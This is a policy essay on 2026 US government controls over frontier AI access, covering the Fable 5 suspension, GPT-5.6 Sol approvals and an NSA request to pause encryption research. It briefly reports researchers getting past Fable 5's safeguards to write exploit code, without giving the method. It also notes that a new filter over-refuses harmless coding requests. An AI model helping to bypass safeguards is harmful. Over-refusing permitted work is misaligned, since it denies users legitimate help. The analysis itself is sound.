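Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that let federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies could choose whether to take part, and officials were still working out the details later that month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

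Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Three days later, the government told it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the instruction as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

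| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both | No customers |
| 26 June | The government allows a limited return of Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request | About 20 approved customers |
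| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after the government lifts its controls | The public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol with the government's approval | The public |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could do the same. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not detail the concern, and the company received only verbal evidence.

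The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, the cybersecurity executive, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond what publicly available models already posed. Officials may have known something that they could not publish and that nobody outside the government could check.

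To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. About two weeks later, Fable refused requests from Hugging Face's staff. Nobody has shown that the new filter caused those refusals, but a company that can lose its main product over one harmful request it fails to block has a strong reason to block too much.

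Defenders also lost time because of the suspension. Anthropic's partners had no access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, about a tenth of the four to five months before Moonshot released a model that matched it in British tests. Foreign partners waited longer because the government's first approval covered only US organisations. Much of the software that Anthropic's partners defend is used worldwide, so a delay for a foreign maintainer can leave American users exposed too.

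OpenAI cooperated from the start, but its customers still had to wait for access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The government approved them one by one, The Next Web (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release also followed official approval. OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing company by company who gets the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

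### A request to pause research

By December, the dispute had reached research that companies had not released at all. Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that an eavesdropper cannot solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in part of this mathematics while testing models that were not yet public. On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

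*The New York Times* reported the next day that the NSA had asked both companies, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed. On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

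In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, which they had expected to take several years. The statement did not mention a pause.

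Their statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports keeping a dangerous discovery quiet while people prepare for it, but opposes slowing the research that leads to discoveries. She argues that encryption becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks from many independent experts, and that nobody can count on a mathematical discovery staying inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in them.

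Events support her second argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too, perhaps in a country that would not warn anyone. A pause would not have removed the weaknesses, which had always been there. However, US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research. That fear is reasonable, because no leading AI company is confident it can keep out the best state hackers. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

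Researchers could limit this danger by stopping once they know a system is weak, without building the full attack. Defenders can then start replacing the system, and a thief would have much less to steal. But people do not always act on a theoretical weakness. PHP's developers argued for two years about a possible flaw and made it their top priority only after outsiders proved it was dangerous.

The NSA also has mixed motives, because it both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. It kept the EternalBlue exploit secret for more than five years because it was useful for spying. This time it encouraged people to replace the weak encryption, which suggests that protection came first. But an agency with both jobs is a poor choice as the only judge of who may study encryption.

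### Why restrictions tend to grow

The June order illustrates the main argument of Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that restrictions on AI work only if governments keep widening them. Suspending Fable 5 could not stop attackers from finding the flaws described in the Amazon report, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find them too. To stop them, the US government would have had to withdraw GPT-5.5 as well, and it had no authority over Moonshot, which is in Beijing. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

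Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a government measure is by asking whether it:

- restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before any has occurred;
- falls on people who are not responsible for the harm;
- relies on emergency or executive powers and bypasses the normal process of making law.

A measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. The June order had all three. Nobody had reported an attack that used the technique, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the executive branch acted alone. A voluntary test before release is much milder.

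Later events partly support their prediction. Officials went from a voluntary review to a compulsory order in ten days, and two weeks later they were approving individual customers. By the end of the year, they had reportedly asked companies to stop a line of research. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", but thinks the handling of the encryption problem was sensible.

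Officials also gave up some control. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13 days. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similarly mixed history. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also relaxed its controls on encryption, but terrorist attacks with dynamite led it to expand FBI surveillance.

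In the bomb-making case, members of Congress could see a proposed restriction and narrow it before it became law. They cannot do this when an agency makes a private request to a company. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, as it was before the public was warned about the encryption weaknesses, but it makes a temporary control that has become permanent harder to notice.

### Power in a few hands

If a fortress works, the people inside it have a capability that nobody else has. This keeps outsiders from misusing the capability but does not stop the people inside from doing so. A government with sole control of a model like Mythos 5 could use it to break into the phones of journalists or political opponents. A company could use it to find flaws in a competitor's products and keep quiet about them. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but customers have to trust that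 they will not.

Companies still make many access decisions without a government order. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a decision can be both responsible and good for business, so a company's motives are hard to judge from outside. Sacks calls the leading closed companies "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accuses them of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. The accusation doesn't fit the public record well, since OpenAI has signed the open letter in favour of open weights and Anthropic denies ever having sought a ban.

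A government can also pressure a company that holds a valuable capability. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and Anthropic sued. There is no public evidence that this dispute led to the June order, but the order showed that the government could shut down Anthropic's best product within hours. Bove notes that this risk could interfere with the company's plans to go public.

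DW reports that the government lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models, a large amount of computing power for government research, and teams to work on shared priorities. Some of this is good safety practice, since officials can't test a model they haven't seen. But Anthropic now has more to lose if it refuses a later government request, such as one for help with surveillance. Trump has also suggested that the government could own part of the leading AI companies. Officials would then have a financial interest in the firms whose models they approve, and in keeping competitors out.

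Having several independent holders would reduce this danger, because a defender turned away by one company could try another, and a government would have to put pressure on all of them. But it would also increase the risk of theft. If each holder has a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, having three holders raises the chance of a leak to about 6 percent. That added risk may be acceptable for a capability that would be dangerous in the hands of a single owner. It would be harder to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because one leak could kill millions of people.

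### Licences, time limits and consent

Elected governments already decide who may handle explosives or dangerous pathogens, and few people regard this as an abuse of power. Voters can remove a government but not an AI company's board. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI also wants a repeatable process. Both companies therefore object mainly to how officials used their power in June.

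A fairer process would begin with a time limit on emergency orders. An order could expire after two weeks unless officials gave written evidence to an independent reviewer. The reviewer would ask whether the model lets attackers do anything they cannot already do with other models. This would probably have settled the matter in June, since answering that question only required giving older models the same task.

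Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a public body such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should check the scores.

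Appeals would help less than they seem to. A company can contest an order in court, but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in response to a request, so it had no formal decision to challenge. A company that depends on government contracts may prefer to comply quietly. Defenders who are denied access are in an even weaker position, because they usually have no right to a reason or a second opinion. AI companies could give them both by a set deadline, and let an outside reviewer examine refusals that affect hospitals and other essential services.

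Advocates of restriction also have a strong reply to the complaint that gatekeepers lack consent. A developer that publishes a model's weights also decides for everyone. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals and water treatment plants would face many more attacks as AI made hacking cheaper. A patient whose operation is cancelled because of such an attack never agreed to the model's release. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong, but the harm from an unrestricted model also falls on such people.

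Supporters of open models can answer that the patient also suffers if the hospital's security staff cannot get a good model. People bear risks they did not choose either way, so consent does not settle the argument. Whether a mistake can be corrected matters more. The government restored Fable 5 within three weeks, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. When the danger is unclear, this favours a short restriction that an independent reviewer can overturn. But Hugging Face's staff could not have waited even a few days for a review, and they had another model to use only because a Chinese company had published one.
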